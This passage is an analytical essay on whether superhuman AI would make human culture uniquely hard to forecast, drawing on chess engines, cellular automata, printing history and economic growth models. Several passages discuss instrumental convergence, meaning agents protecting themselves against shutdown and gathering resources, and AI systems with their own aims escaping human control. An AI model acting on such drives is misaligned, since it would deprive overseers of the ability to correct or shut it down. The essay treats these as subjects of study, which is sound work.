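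So programs that would beat almost any of these players could not predict exactly what the players would do next, and a program built to predict human moves still gets more than two in five wrong. This matters for the uniqueness claim because superintelligence would not introduce this kind of unpredictability. The exact actions of ordinary people were already unpredictable, even to much stronger players who could see the whole board.

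The same experiment provides some evidence about whether weaker players can predict stronger ones. The Maia programs, which were built to imitate club players and not to predict Stockfish, chose the same move as Stockfish between 42 and 46 percent of the time when Stockfish was searching fifteen half-moves ahead. A typical position offers about thirty legal moves, so this is far better than guessing, though many of the matches must have been obvious moves such as recapturing a piece.

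Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence. The chess figures fit that rule poorly. The version of Maia trained on players rated around 1900 agreed with Stockfish only four percentage points more often than the version trained on players rated around 1100, although a 1900 player would almost always beat an 1100 player.

A forecaster who often predicts single moves correctly will still rarely predict a long series of them. If the forecaster has a 46 percent chance of getting each move right, and the chances are independent, the probability of getting ten in a row is about 1 in 2,400. Someone who tries to predict the future by working out a superintelligence's decisions one at a time will go wrong almost immediately.

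People can learn to predict some superhuman choices, as a small experiment with four grandmasters shows. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looked inside AlphaZero, a program that taught itself superhuman chess, for patterns that its own games explained better than human games did. The grandmasters worked on difficult positions that illustrated these patterns, saw AlphaZero's answers, and then took a test on new positions.

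| Grandmaster | Matched AlphaZero before studying | Matched AlphaZero after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The percentages rest on only twelve or sixteen positions per grandmaster in each round, and the fourth grandmaster's gain amounts to a single extra correct answer. The positions may also have varied in difficulty. Still, all four improved, and one went from no correct answers to five out of twelve. This supports Hanson's view that people can learn new concepts from an explanation. It gives less support to forecasting, since the grandmasters improved only after studying AlphaZero's play, and people cannot study a superintelligence's decisions before it exists.

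### Knowing who will win

Vinge ran into the problem of predicting exact actions long before he wrote about the singularity. As a young writer, he tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The magazine editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him that he could not write this story and "Neither can anyone else." This was a difficulty for a novelist, as was the "opaque wall" of 1993, and a forecaster may need much less detail.

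The article *Vingean uncertainty* names a state of mind after Vinge, in which people thinking about a sufficiently intelligent agent become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final result. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew it would try to win and could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves.

Chess ratings put a number on this. On the Elo scale, which chess organizations use to rate players, a player who is D points stronger than the opponent has an expected score of

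E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

In chess's Elo rating system, a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.50. A 400-point advantage raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.91, and an 800-point advantage raises it to 0.99. As the gap widens, the result becomes nearly certain, but the weaker player gets no better at guessing the stronger player's moves.

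In an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky uses Kasparov to explain what such a belief contains. Yudkowsky plays chess too badly to predict different moves for Kasparov and for a much weaker player he calls Mr. G, so in any position he would guess that either man will make the move Yudkowsky thinks is best. But he does expect the final position to be a win for Kasparov, and a game can test that prediction.

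*Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue. A forecaster assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make. At the start of a game, for example, the forecaster can give each of the twenty legal moves 5 percent. RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The forecaster therefore has the same expectations about both programs' next move in every position, but should expect to lose to Deep Blue and has a good chance against RandomBlue.

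This is possible because the forecaster hasn't worked out which of the twenty moves are good. Deep Blue's choices depend on that missing information, and RandomBlue's do not. If Deep Blue makes a move that looks absurd, the forecaster should suspect there is a good reason for it, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The twenty probabilities of 5 percent accurately reflect what the forecaster knows but are nearly useless, while the single probability that Deep Blue will win is very useful. Inferring the strong claim from Yampolskiy's proof is the same mistake as inferring that the forecaster can't predict a win because they can't predict the moves.

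Chess makes this unusually easy, however. The rules define winning, and the programmers chose that goal themselves. The ratings come from thousands of past results, whereas a new kind of machine has no record. The program can also act only by moving pieces. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* observes that a novice cannot imagine everything a program might do on the board, but does know that it will not knock the board over. An AI that can write messages and spend money is not limited in this way.

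### When nobody knows the goal, or there are many goals

In one variant of chess, players win by losing all their pieces. A spectator may know that a program is superb at the game it is playing without knowing whether that game is standard chess or this variant. The spectator can then predict that the program will win, but not whether it will checkmate its opponent or lose all its own pieces.

More generally, the chance of an outcome is the sum, over all the goals an agent might have, of the chance that it has the goal times the chance that the outcome follows from it:

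P(outcome) = Σ P(goal) × P(outcome given goal)

Greater intelligence pushes the second factor toward 0 or 1, because a very capable agent nearly always gets what it wants, but does not change the first. If ten goals are equally likely and each leads to a different world, each world has a 10 percent chance however capable the agent becomes. People can therefore be confident about the outcome only if they know the goal, and Yampolskiy notes that in most real cases they may know it only in vague terms, such as making the world better.

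Even if we know an AI's goal exactly, we can predict only part of the outcome. Someone who knows that Deep Blue will win does not know which squares the pieces will stand on at the end. Similarly, if people gave a superintelligence the goal of ending poverty, many different societies would satisfy it. Their weddings, music and party politics would be hard to forecast from the goal alone, because they would depend on how the superintelligence reached it. Yampolskiy raises this uncertainty about the route as a safety problem, because he thinks that most routes to any desirable state of the world have harmful side effects.

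A forecaster is also less confident when several capable agents want different things. Two equal players each have an expected score of 0.50, and that doesn't change if both improve by 1,000 rating points, so the extra intelligence does not help the forecaster predict who will win. Outside games, the result may be one that nobody intended. Every driver in a traffic jam wants to get home quickly, and a forecaster who reasoned only from the drivers' goals would expect traffic to flow freely.

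Culture is usually like this. No one person or company decides what slang teenagers will use in ten years. Vingean uncertainty gives us good reason for confidence about the outcome when one agent has a known goal and enough power to achieve it. It gives us much less reason in a world of many AI systems, companies, governments and families, even one that superhuman minds have transformed.

### Predictions that reach past the threshold

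Several writers have nevertheless made predictions about the world after superintelligence. Bostrom and Nielsen made theirs in 1998 as direct replies to Vinge. The last prediction below is that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals.

| Prediction | What it assumes | What it reveals about daily life |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence spreads through space at a large fraction of the speed of light (Bostrom) | It has a use for more matter and energy, and nothing stops it | Almost nothing |
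| Competing agents behave as economic theory expects (Bostrom) | Several independent agents exist and pursue stable aims | Something about prices and pay |
| The world settles into a state that its makers valued (Bostrom) | The makers build in the values they intended, and those values prevail | Potentially a great deal, but only to someone who knows the values |
| Nothing happens that physical law forbids (Nielsen) | Physicists have the relevant laws right | Very little, since physics permits nearly every custom |
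| Agents gather resources and protect themselves | They have goals that extend into the future | Who controls land and energy, but not how people live |

Bostrom's forecast of space colonization is bold and specific. At half the speed of light, the expansion would reach the nearest star system in about eight and a half years. But a superintelligence whose only goal was to prove a particular theorem and then stop might never leave Earth. Even if the forecast is right, it leaves open whether people on Earth will live in comfort or all be dead.

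The prediction about competition is closer to ordinary life. If running one more AI worker costs a dollar an hour, competition should push pay for the same work down toward a dollar an hour. But this requires several independent agents, and Bostrom himself suspected that there might not be several. The prediction also covers only "some aspects" of their behavior, and economic theory does not always produce a steady forecast, as the chaotic prices in Hamacher's model show.

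Bostrom's third prediction could be the most informative about culture. He argued that people will build the first superintelligences, or become them, and so should be able to influence the superintelligences' values. Advanced technology would then let the superintelligences reshape the world to fit those values. A forecaster could list the values that influential people were likely to hold at the time, and each would correspond to an "attractor," a state containing as much of that value as possible. Bostrom thought the list might be fairly short.

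That argument holds only if the makers avoid mistakes. Bostrom accepted that they might give a machine unintended values, although he treated this as a serious error, not the normal case. He also conceded that people who knew the machine's values might still be unable to calculate which physical arrangement would maximize them. The makers might instead want everyone to be free to live as they choose. The forecast would then be correct, but the forecaster would still face the original question of what people will choose.

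Nielsen looks for things that even a superintelligence could not do. Physicists have a strong reason to think that signaling faster than light is one of them, because special relativity implies that anyone who could do it could also send messages into the past. In 1982, physicists showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. They derived this from facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s, so people can learn new limits on future technology without new physics. Nielsen added that computer scientists had proved some problems too hard for any conventional or quantum computer to solve efficiently.

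One objection is that people in the tenth century also had beliefs about what was possible, yet could not have anticipated the twentieth. Yampolskiy quotes an argument against assuming that the present generation is the first to have the true laws of the universe. This is a fair warning about speculative physics, but it is less convincing against results that have survived later scientific revolutions. For example, physicists ruled out perpetual-motion machines before relativity and quantum mechanics, and they still do.

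Nielsen's exclusions are probably the most secure predictions in the table, and they are enough to refute the strong claim in its most general form. They are also the least informative about culture, as he recognized. Asked whether people could foresee how social, political and economic institutions would develop, he answered, "I'm not sure." He noted that twentieth-century science had shown how hard this is even within existing societies.

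Writers on AI use the idea of instrumental convergence, that agents with different final goals share some intermediate ones, to try to predict behavior when the final goal is unknown. Energy is useful for almost any purpose, for example, and a switched-off agent usually cannot achieve its aims. *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this reasoning with a giant alien machine. An engineer who found superconducting cables inside it could infer that an intelligent designer had put them there to carry electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for.

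Yampolskiy goes further and calls such goals universal, which is too strong, because an agent whose only goal was to shut itself down by noon would have no reason to preserve itself afterward. He also reports an analysis that reduces all these goals to a single drive to become the most intelligent agent possible, and adds that this drive might have side effects that make agents harder to predict. The examples are good support for the weaker claim that most long-term goals give an agent some reason to acquire resources. That claim gives people a reason to worry about who will control farmland and power stations, but it does not help them predict culture, such as what songs anyone will sing.

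### Predictable in outline

Most of these predictions give up detail to gain reliability. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld studied how far this tradeoff can go. They worked with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that a fixed rule updates step by step. In the simplest kind, each cell is black or white, and its next color depends only on its current color and those of its two neighbors. The three cells can have eight color combinations, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

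Some of these rules produce patterns so complicated that there appears to be no shortcut for predicting them. To find the pattern after a million steps, someone has to run the rule a million times or do an equally long calculation. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility, and he suggested that it explains why complex systems in nature are so hard to understand.

Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether the same systems might become predictable to someone who wanted only a rough picture. They grouped neighboring cells into blocks and replaced each block with a single coarse cell, which throws information away. Then they looked for a new rule that would govern the coarse cells. The test was strict. Running the original rule and then blurring the result had to give exactly the same answer as blurring the starting row and then running the new rule. If C is the blurring,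 A the original rule, B the new one and T the number of original steps in each coarse step, then for every starting row a and every number of coarse steps t:

C(Aᵀᵗ(a)) = Bᵗ(C(a))

They found a coarse version for 240 of the 256 rules. They could not say whether the other 16 failed for a fundamental reason or because the search needed more computing power. A rule with a coarse version is not always predictable, because some coarse versions are as complicated as the originals.

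Rule 146, one of the successes, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which a black cell stays black only if both its neighbors are black too, so every black region shrinks steadily from its edges. If a solid stretch of 30 black cells fills ten blocks, with no all-black block on either side, it loses one block from each end every three steps, and after fifteen steps no all-black block remains there. A forecaster can know this without being able to predict the color of any particular cell in the surrounding pattern.

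But nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. The only one of the 256 rules that the two physicists knew to be irreducible was rule 110, which can carry out any computation that a computer can. They found a predictable coarse version of it too, but its predictions reveal nothing interesting about the pattern. Rule 110 never generates the sequence white, black, white, black, white, which can appear only in the starting row. Each coarse cell records whether a block contains that sequence, so every coarse cell is blank after the first step and stays blank.

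In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld argue that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse description if the blocks are large enough. Other researchers have applied the idea to people. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) concludes that a predictive theory may simply depend on describing a system at the right level.

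These results improve on Kurzweil's comparison of technology with a gas because they do not depend on random movements canceling out. They show that a system can be predictable in outline even when its details are unpredictable in principle. A society run by superhuman minds would therefore not be impossible to forecast just because it was too complex to simulate, which removes one possible argument for the strong claim.

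But forecasters of cellular automata cannot choose which coarse questions have answers. Israeli and Goldenfeld searched through ways of coarse-graining each rule and kept the ones that worked, whether or not the result was interesting. Someone who wants to know about marriage in 2066 has already chosen the question, and a predictable description of that society might leave marriage out.

No one can search for coarse rules in a society that does not exist yet. Demographers can estimate how many 70-year-olds will be alive in 2066 from the number of 30-year-olds in 2026, without predicting what any of them will do. The method works because death rates usually change slowly. A superintelligence that cured aging, or killed most people, would make the estimate badly wrong. So a forecaster who relies on coarse rules also has to judge which of them will still hold after superhuman AI arrives.

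## Whether earlier inventions were any more foreseeable

The claim that AI makes the future of human culture uniquely unpredictable compares AI with earlier inventions, so evidence about AI alone cannot support it. Forecasts made in 2026 about marriage, religion and politics in 2066 may prove wrong, but that would make AI special only if people had predicted the effects of farming, writing, printing, steam power or the internet more accurately. It is easy to assume that they did, because the effects of an old invention seem obvious to anyone who learned about them afterward.

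The computer scientist Nick Szabo objected that if a singularity is a point past which people cannot predict, then the stock market is a continuous singularity, and so is most of the weather. His examples fit only partly. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in Chicago on a given day next July, but anyone can predict that July will be warmer than January, because the climate changes slowly. Defenders of AI's uniqueness think it would change the background regularities that, like the climate, make rough forecasts possible. The fair comparison is therefore with earlier inventions that also changed such regularities.

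### What churchmen foresaw about printing

Printing is a good test because it helped change European culture and officials wrote down early what they expected from it. Johannes Gutenberg was printing in Mainz by 1450. In 1485 Berthold of Henneberg, the archbishop of Mainz, banned the translation of books into German unless scholars at Mainz or Erfurt had approved them. In the edict, which Kawohl quotes at length in *Commentary on Privilege of the Prince-Bishop of Würzburg*, Berthold called printing a divine art but complained that vain or greedy men were abusing it. He feared that scripture in German would fall into the hands of "ignorant and unlearned men and women" who could not pick out its true meaning.

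Other churchmen also worried that uneducated readers might come to think themselves smarter than their priests, according to University of Bern's *Media change*. In 1501 Pope Alexander VI ordered archbishops to forbid the printing of books without church approval, as History of Information's *Pope Alexander VI Confirms & Expands Censorship* recounts. These men were right about how printing could threaten the clergy's authority. In 1517 Martin Luther began his public quarrel with the church, and he went on to reach ordinary readers through works printed in German.

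Some churchmen also foresaw how useful the press would be to them. The scholar Nicholas of Cusa, who died in 1464, realized it could protect service books from copyists' changes. Rudolf of Scherenberg, the prince-bishop of Würzburg, brought in three printers to produce a uniform book of daily prayers in 1479. He also used printed broadsheets to argue his side of a feud over a dead nobleman's estate.

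Yet people who worked with printed books misunderstood simple facts about them. In 1485, proofreaders in Regensburg checked a new missal copy by copy and thought it was something like a divine miracle that all the copies matched. Two years later, officials in Freising were still examining every copy of a new prayer book, although any error in one would have been in all of them.

The largest effects of printing seem to have surprised everyone. In *The Information Age and the Printing Press*, Dewar (1998) draws on the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein and counts the Protestant Reformation and the shift to a sun-centered universe among printing's unintended consequences. The Reformation only partly matched the danger Berthold had described, because he worried about unlearned readers and left scholars free to study in Latin. On Eisenstein's account, printed editions of the Bible and the early Christian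 writers let scholars see how much the texts disagreed, and this may have prompted Luther, a university professor, to develop his theology. The church had helped supply this evidence by printing heavily itself.

In June 1525, forty years after the edict, Luther, a former monk, married Katharina von Bora, a former nun. A careful forecaster in 1485 could have predicted more heresy, because the bishops had recently faced it. In 1476, crowds reportedly as large as 40,000 had gone to hear Hans Böhm, a young shepherd who preached the abolition of taxes and class distinctions, before the authorities in Würzburg burned him at the stake. But the forecaster would hardly have predicted married clergy, closed monasteries and a permanent split in Western Christianity. It would have been even harder to deduce from a machine for copying prayer books that Nicolaus Copernicus would compare the ancient astronomers,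 find them inconsistent and, in 1543, publish a theory that put the sun at the center.

Historians disagree about how far printing caused these events, and Dewar acknowledges that Eisenstein's wider claims are controversial. But even if printing played a smaller role, contemporaries still failed to foresee the events. They predicted best where the future resembled something they had already seen, such as heresy among laypeople. By 1485 they also had thirty-five years of experience with printed books, so people in 1450 could probably have foreseen even less.

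### Popper's argument about knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that failures like these were unavoidable. He was attacking what he called historicism, the belief that someone who discovers the laws of historical development can foretell the future. Marxism was his leading example. In a 1957 preface quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he announced that he had shown such prediction to be impossible "for strictly logical reasons." The core of the argument is short:

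1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Few people would dispute that knowledge influences history. The claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge rests on the idea that a complete prediction of a discovery would already be the discovery. Someone who wrote down the theory of relativity in 1890 would have done Einstein's work fifteen years early. This rules out predicting the content of new knowledge, but people can still predict that a certain kind of knowledge will arrive. A government that pays for a hundred vaccine trials can reasonably expect a vaccine without knowing which one will work.

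The conclusion also goes further than the premises, because knowledge influences history without determining all of it. Popper himself accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under stated conditions, as economists do. His argument shows at most that people cannot predict the parts of history that depend on the content of later discoveries, though these are still a large part. For example, Berthold could not have foreseen Copernicus's influence without knowing what Copernicus would say.

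In *The same old historicism, now on AI*, Perone (2017) applies Popper's criticism to Kurzweil. Perone objects only to presenting the predictions as science, not to the predictions themselves. An article in Mises Wire mentions that some people defend Marx by saying he described tendencies and made no unconditional predictions. Kurzweil can't easily use this defense, because he gives dates. A better defense is that he mainly predicts the pace of technology, not the content of discoveries.

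Popper's argument supports something close to the strong claim, but it counts against the uniqueness claim because it applies to the printers of 1450 and the engine builders of 1780 as much as to AI companies. If it is sound, the course of history was unpredictable long before computers existed.

Someone who thinks human-level AI is a unique case can still argue that it would make the future harder to predict than earlier inventions did. Suppose AI makes knowledge grow ten times as fast. Forty years would then produce as much new knowledge as four centuries at the old pace, and someone in 2026 asking about 2066 would be in roughly the position of someone in 1626 asking about 2026. The limit of foresight would be much closer, but people would be ignorant of what lies beyond it for the same reason as before.

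### The industrial revolution as an earlier singularity

The statistician Cosma Shalizi argues in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) that the singularity was the industrial revolution and was over by the end of 1918. In his account, technology grew exponentially, and even geniuses could not predict its course far ahead. Industry transformed how people lived and thought, overcame old limits of distance and time, and joined people to machines. Markets and bureaucracies became vast information-processing systems that constantly expanded and treated people as disposable.

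Shalizi gives no evidence for the items on his checklist, but some exists for the claim about extrapolation. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, the economist David Roodman describes fitting a model of accelerating growth to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 1700. The model gave only about a 10 percent chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it was. An economist in 1700 with the same data would therefore have found the next 120 years surprising, though not astonishing. Output is also easier to extrapolate than customs or beliefs.

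A writer for The New Atlantis replied to Shalizi that if people can debate whether a singularity has happened, it cannot be the one its believers hope for. This is a fair point about their hopes, but people can fail to foresee a change even if their descendants disagree about what to call it. A reader raised a stronger objection by quoting Vinge's statement that "superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." On that definition Shalizi is wrong, because steam engines were not superhuman minds. But the definition makes AI unique only in what causes the change, and leaves open whether the future becomes any harder to forecast.

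Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, holds that no past transition was strictly a singularity, because societies eventually developed norms and institutions to govern each one. This history is more encouraging about governing new technologies than about predicting their effects, since people often learn to govern a change only after it has surprised them. The British Parliament, for example, restricted child labor in factories after factory owners had been employing children for decades.

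Lorrey's idea of a moving horizon would explain why the industrial revolution no longer looks like a singularity. In the posts by Finney and colleagues, he argued that people always consider themselves ordinary humans, however advanced they are, and place the superhuman somewhere ahead. He thought people who used the internet in 1998 had already passed the horizon as it appeared to people without modern technology. He expected societies that could not understand one another to exist side by side, like an extreme generation gap. If he was right, every era has had its own horizon, and AI will bring another.

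Vinge replied by pointing to the size of the change and the loss of personal identity. His point about size is more about adjusting to change than foreseeing it, since people can adjust to inventions they could never have predicted.

The loss of identity also matters less than it seems, because long-range forecasters have always made predictions about other people. Most adults who read Berthold's edict were dead by 1525, but they could assume that their successors would be human and would want food, status and children. Forecasters might lose that assumption if machines or radically altered people came to run the world, so this part of Vinge's reply does distinguish AI from printing.

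### The best case for uniqueness

AI may differ from earlier inventions by changing who does the inventing. Yudkowsky argued in the 1998 exchange that once technology can increase intelligence, progress reinforces itself and no longer follows the curve set by human intelligence. Writing and the scientific method are partial precedents. Sullivan called paper an important cognitive enhancement and pointed out that engineers were already using each generation of chips to design the next. In all these cases, people still chose the problems and judged the answers.

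John Clark identified a clearer difference, which is that an AI could change its own design as readily as its ideas. Humans can pass on what they learn through culture, but their brains change only very slowly. Hanson agreed that this suggested faster change, other things being equal, but said the dispute was over how much faster. Such machines might also make better forecasts than people do. The scientific method both sped up change and made many predictions more accurate.

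AI is also unusually general. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson argues that even a spectacular improvement in one industry does little for the whole economy, because in rich countries farming, mining, energy, communications, transportation and construction each make up a small share of economic activity. But wages account for about two-thirds of all income, so a machine that could replace most human labor would affect nearly everything.

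Human-level AI would affect so many activities that forecasters could not assume the rest of life would stay the same. Someone thinking about the press in 1450 could imagine that one change and assume that plowing and sailing would go on as before. But farming and industry were nearly as general as AI would be, since each changed how most people spent their days. Hanson estimates that the transition to farming took a few thousand years and the transition to industry a few centuries. AI would be unusual if it brought as broad a change within a few decades.

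Such a change might come faster than society could adjust. Finney feared a "social shear," in which some people pushed ahead as fast as they could, others hung back, and others tried to hold society together. Hanson answered that people have always had more ideas than they could put into practice, so the rate at which society can absorb change has long limited growth. Telephones, for example, took 75 years to reach half of American households, according to Dewar. If Hanson is right, slow absorption would help forecasters, because customs that change slowly are easier to predict.

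Hanson's later article describes how that limit might weaken. Organizations would put fast machine minds in key positions, and slow human committees and regulators would lose influence. Printing offers no precedent for this, because a press could only reproduce decisions that a bishop had already made.

Perhaps the strongest reason to expect AI's effects to be less foreseeable than those of earlier inventions is that it may add agents with aims of their own. Corporations are the closest thing to a precedent. Sullivan described companies in Silicon Valley forming, dissolving and recombining, and compared the effort to reach the Moon to a huge structure that took shape and then dissolved. Shalizi wrote that markets and bureaucracies have a "drive" to expand, although he thought "purpose" too human a word for it. Organizations that no single person fully understands have long influenced culture,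 yet forecasters can still predict some of what they do, partly by assuming that companies seek profit.

But corporations consist of people, who get tired, resign, go on strike and have families. A company that wanted to abolish weekends would have to persuade its own staff. AI systems with their own aims and enough power would not face that restraint. The argument depends on AI systems having such aims and on people losing or giving up control. Even then, someone who knew the aims might predict the outcome better than before, as a spectator can predict that a strong chess player will win.

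No earlier invention combined all of these features. That is a good reason to expect worse forecasts, but not a basis for estimating how much worse they would be.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson used the earlier breaks to try to forecast the next one. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divided two million years of economic history into growth modes. In each mode, world output doubles at a steady rate until a faster way of growing takes over. He combined an old mode x with a new mode y using the formula

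C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Here a controls how abrupt the transition is, from very gradual when a is near zero to sudden when a is large. With a = 1, the formula adds the two modes. The best-fitting value of a was 2.4 for the transition to farming and 0.094 for the transition to industry. Hanson suggests that farming replaced hunting abruptly because the two competed for land and labor, whereas farming and industry helped each other.

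| Mode | Time for output to double | When it became dominant | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2,000,000 BC | About 150 times as fast as the growth of animal brains |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 250 times as fast |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | About 145 times as fast |

Output was actually doubling about every fifteen years when Hanson wrote. His explanation was that the slow transition to industry was still under way. If the next growth mode is faster than industry by one of the factors in the table, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. At one doubling every two weeks, the economy would grow about 67 million-fold in a year.

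Hanson's IEEE Spectrum article uses rounder numbers and gives a doubling time of a week to a month, but its starting doubling time of fifteen years and speed-ups of 60 to 250 times imply three weeks to three months. The forecast is thus sensitive to the starting rate. The date of the next transition is even less certain. Hanson got dates from 1976 to 2120, depending on which feature of past modes he assumed would repeat, and two of them had already passed.

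He tested the model by fitting it only to data up to 1900. It gave a doubling time of 6.4 years for industry, very close to the later estimate, but put the transition forty years too late. It predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, but it actually grew 37-fold. A simpler model that added four exponential curves predicted 35-fold growth. These are respectable results, but they don't show that the models could have forecast a new growth mode, because the data already included the start of the industrial revolution and the models only had to extend it.

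By the model's formula, growth in 2020 should have been about halfway between the farming and industrial rates, or roughly 5.5 percent a year, but the world economy grew by about 3 to 4 percent a year in the 2010s. This may be only weak evidence against a future break. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* points out that growth in the current mode may be slower than on a constantly accelerating curve and still give way to a much faster mode.

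The main weakness is the small amount of evidence. Hanson had 54 data points, the oldest of which are rough guesses about prehistoric population, and only three speed-ups, one of them based on animal brains. Roodman thinks the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may add little to verbal argument. He also notes that if the pattern continued, another mode could follow within days and double output in seconds, so a theory of separate modes still implies something like a singularity. In a later version of the paper, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

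The model also describes output, not culture. Its farming mode is a single steady growth curve that spans the temples of Egypt, the rise of Buddhism, Christianity and Islam, and Luther's break with Rome. Hanson says that writing and computers did not change the basic growth rate either. A culture can therefore change enormously while output keeps growing at the same rate, and a forecaster who predicted the next growth mode might still know nothing about its religions.

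If Hanson is right, AI could start the third great acceleration in human history. It would then be one of a small class of inventions. He says that similar predictions made before the first two accelerations would have seemed just as fantastic.

### How long-range forecasts have gone wrong

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces forecasts of runaway progress back to the historian Henry Adams. Early in the twentieth century, Adams took the doubling rate of coal extraction as evidence for a general law of acceleration, which he later extended to human thought. He predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025, but it has not. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues used a hyperbolic curve to predict that the human population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026, and they put that date in the title of their article.

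Critics of exponential forecasts have made mistakes too. Theodore Modis, who has long disputed Kurzweil's curves, prefers S-shaped ones that level off. In 2005 he estimated that internet use would stabilize at about 72 percent. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92 percent and still rising. Modis's forecast should have been fairly easy to make, because the number cannot exceed 100 percent and much of the growth had already happened.

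Fisher and Severini conclude that disputes about AI's long-term effects rest largely on beliefs about history. They think science cannot settle three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead people can reasonably predict technology, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stall. They are right that technical experts have no special authority on how history unfolds, but evidence can bear on these questions even if it cannot prove an answer. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity has been halving about every thirteen years, which is evidence against automatic acceleration. METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace, mostly because AI now does some of the research, supports acceleration.

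They also warn that people who believe advanced AI is inevitable may race to build it and so make their own prediction come true. Berthold's edict had the opposite aim, since he forecast the spread of German scripture in order to prevent it. Even before AI, forecasts of social change could influence the outcome in either direction.

### What a demonstration would require

To show that AI is unique, researchers would first need to know how well people forecast the effects of earlier inventions. They would need to collect dated predictions about society and culture from the early years of printing, steam power, the car and the internet. They would have to choose these without regard to how they turned out, or famous blunders and lucky guesses would distort the result. Printing's effects may have been unusually hard to foresee, and historians remember it partly for its surprises. Researchers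 would then compare these predictions with similar ones about AI covering equally long periods, and rule out other causes of any difference in accuracy, such as war.

One way to score yes-or-no predictions is the Brier score. If p is the probability that a forecaster gave to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the score is the average of

(p − o)²

On yes-or-no questions, a perfect forecaster has a Brier score of 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. Suppose that well-informed people in the past scored 0.23 on questions about customs forty years ahead. Forecasters who faced AI and knew nothing could still score 0.25 by answering 50 percent every time. So if earlier long-range forecasts were nearly worthless, AI could not make new ones much worse.

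Those who argue that AI makes the future uniquely unpredictable would therefore do better to look at short-range forecasts, which have usually been accurate. If five-year forecasts of marriage rates, church attendance or party loyalty began to fail because of AI, and similar forecasts had not failed after the internet arrived, that would be strong evidence for their view.

Nobody seems to have made such a comparison. Vinge relied on analogies with animals and his intuition about new kinds of minds. Kurzweil placed the singularity in a long series of earlier steps. The features that set AI apart from earlier inventions make it plausible that its effects are uniquely unpredictable, but defenders of that claim have not shown that people in 2026 are less able to predict the culture of 2066 than people in 1485 were to predict that of 1525.

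## From smarter machines to human culture

Printing changed religion by changing what people could learn from one another, and researchers define culture by this kind of learning. In *Machine culture* (2023), Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues define it as information that people acquire from others and that can affect their behavior. This includes languages, manners, songs, religious beliefs and party loyalties, but not what people inherit genetically or work out alone.

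Vinge and Kurzweil argued mainly about minds and machines, so their conclusions extend to culture only if AI changes what people learn from others. Such changes could make culture harder to forecast. AI can supply songs, arguments and moral ideas that no person would have thought of, and spread them to millions in a day. It may persuade people to give up beliefs. It may also take over the work around which people have arranged the weekend, the school day and retirement.

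AI could also make culture easier to forecast. If hundreds of millions of people consult the same few models, they may come to write and think more alike. A forecaster who knew the models' usual answers could then predict a good deal about the people who rely on them.

### How predictable culture was before AI

AI can only remove predictability that culture already had. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, measured that predictability in one small part of culture. They built a website where 14,341 people, most of them recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs, while the rest also saw how many earlier visitors had downloaded each song.

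The researchers randomly assigned the visitors who saw download counts to eight "worlds." Each world kept its own counts, which started at zero. All the worlds had the same songs and similar groups of listeners, so a song could do better in one world than another only through chance and the listeners' influence on one another.

To score a song's unpredictability, the researchers took its share of all downloads in each world and averaged the gaps between every pair of worlds. Eight worlds make 28 pairs, so if mⱼ is the song's share in world j:

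u = (sum of |mⱼ − mₖ| over all pairs) / 28

If a song gets 2 percent of the downloads in four worlds and 6 percent in the other four, its share differs by 4 points in 16 of the 28 pairs of worlds, which gives a score of about 2.3 points. A song with the same share in every world scores zero.

Success varied more between the eight worlds than between random halves of the group that chose independently. It varied even more when a second experiment listed the songs by popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. The songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did badly and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and colleagues concluded that there are "inherent limits on the predictability of outcomes," however much skill or information a forecaster has. A related experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd astray*,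 inverted the true popularity ranking, and for most songs the false popularity became real.

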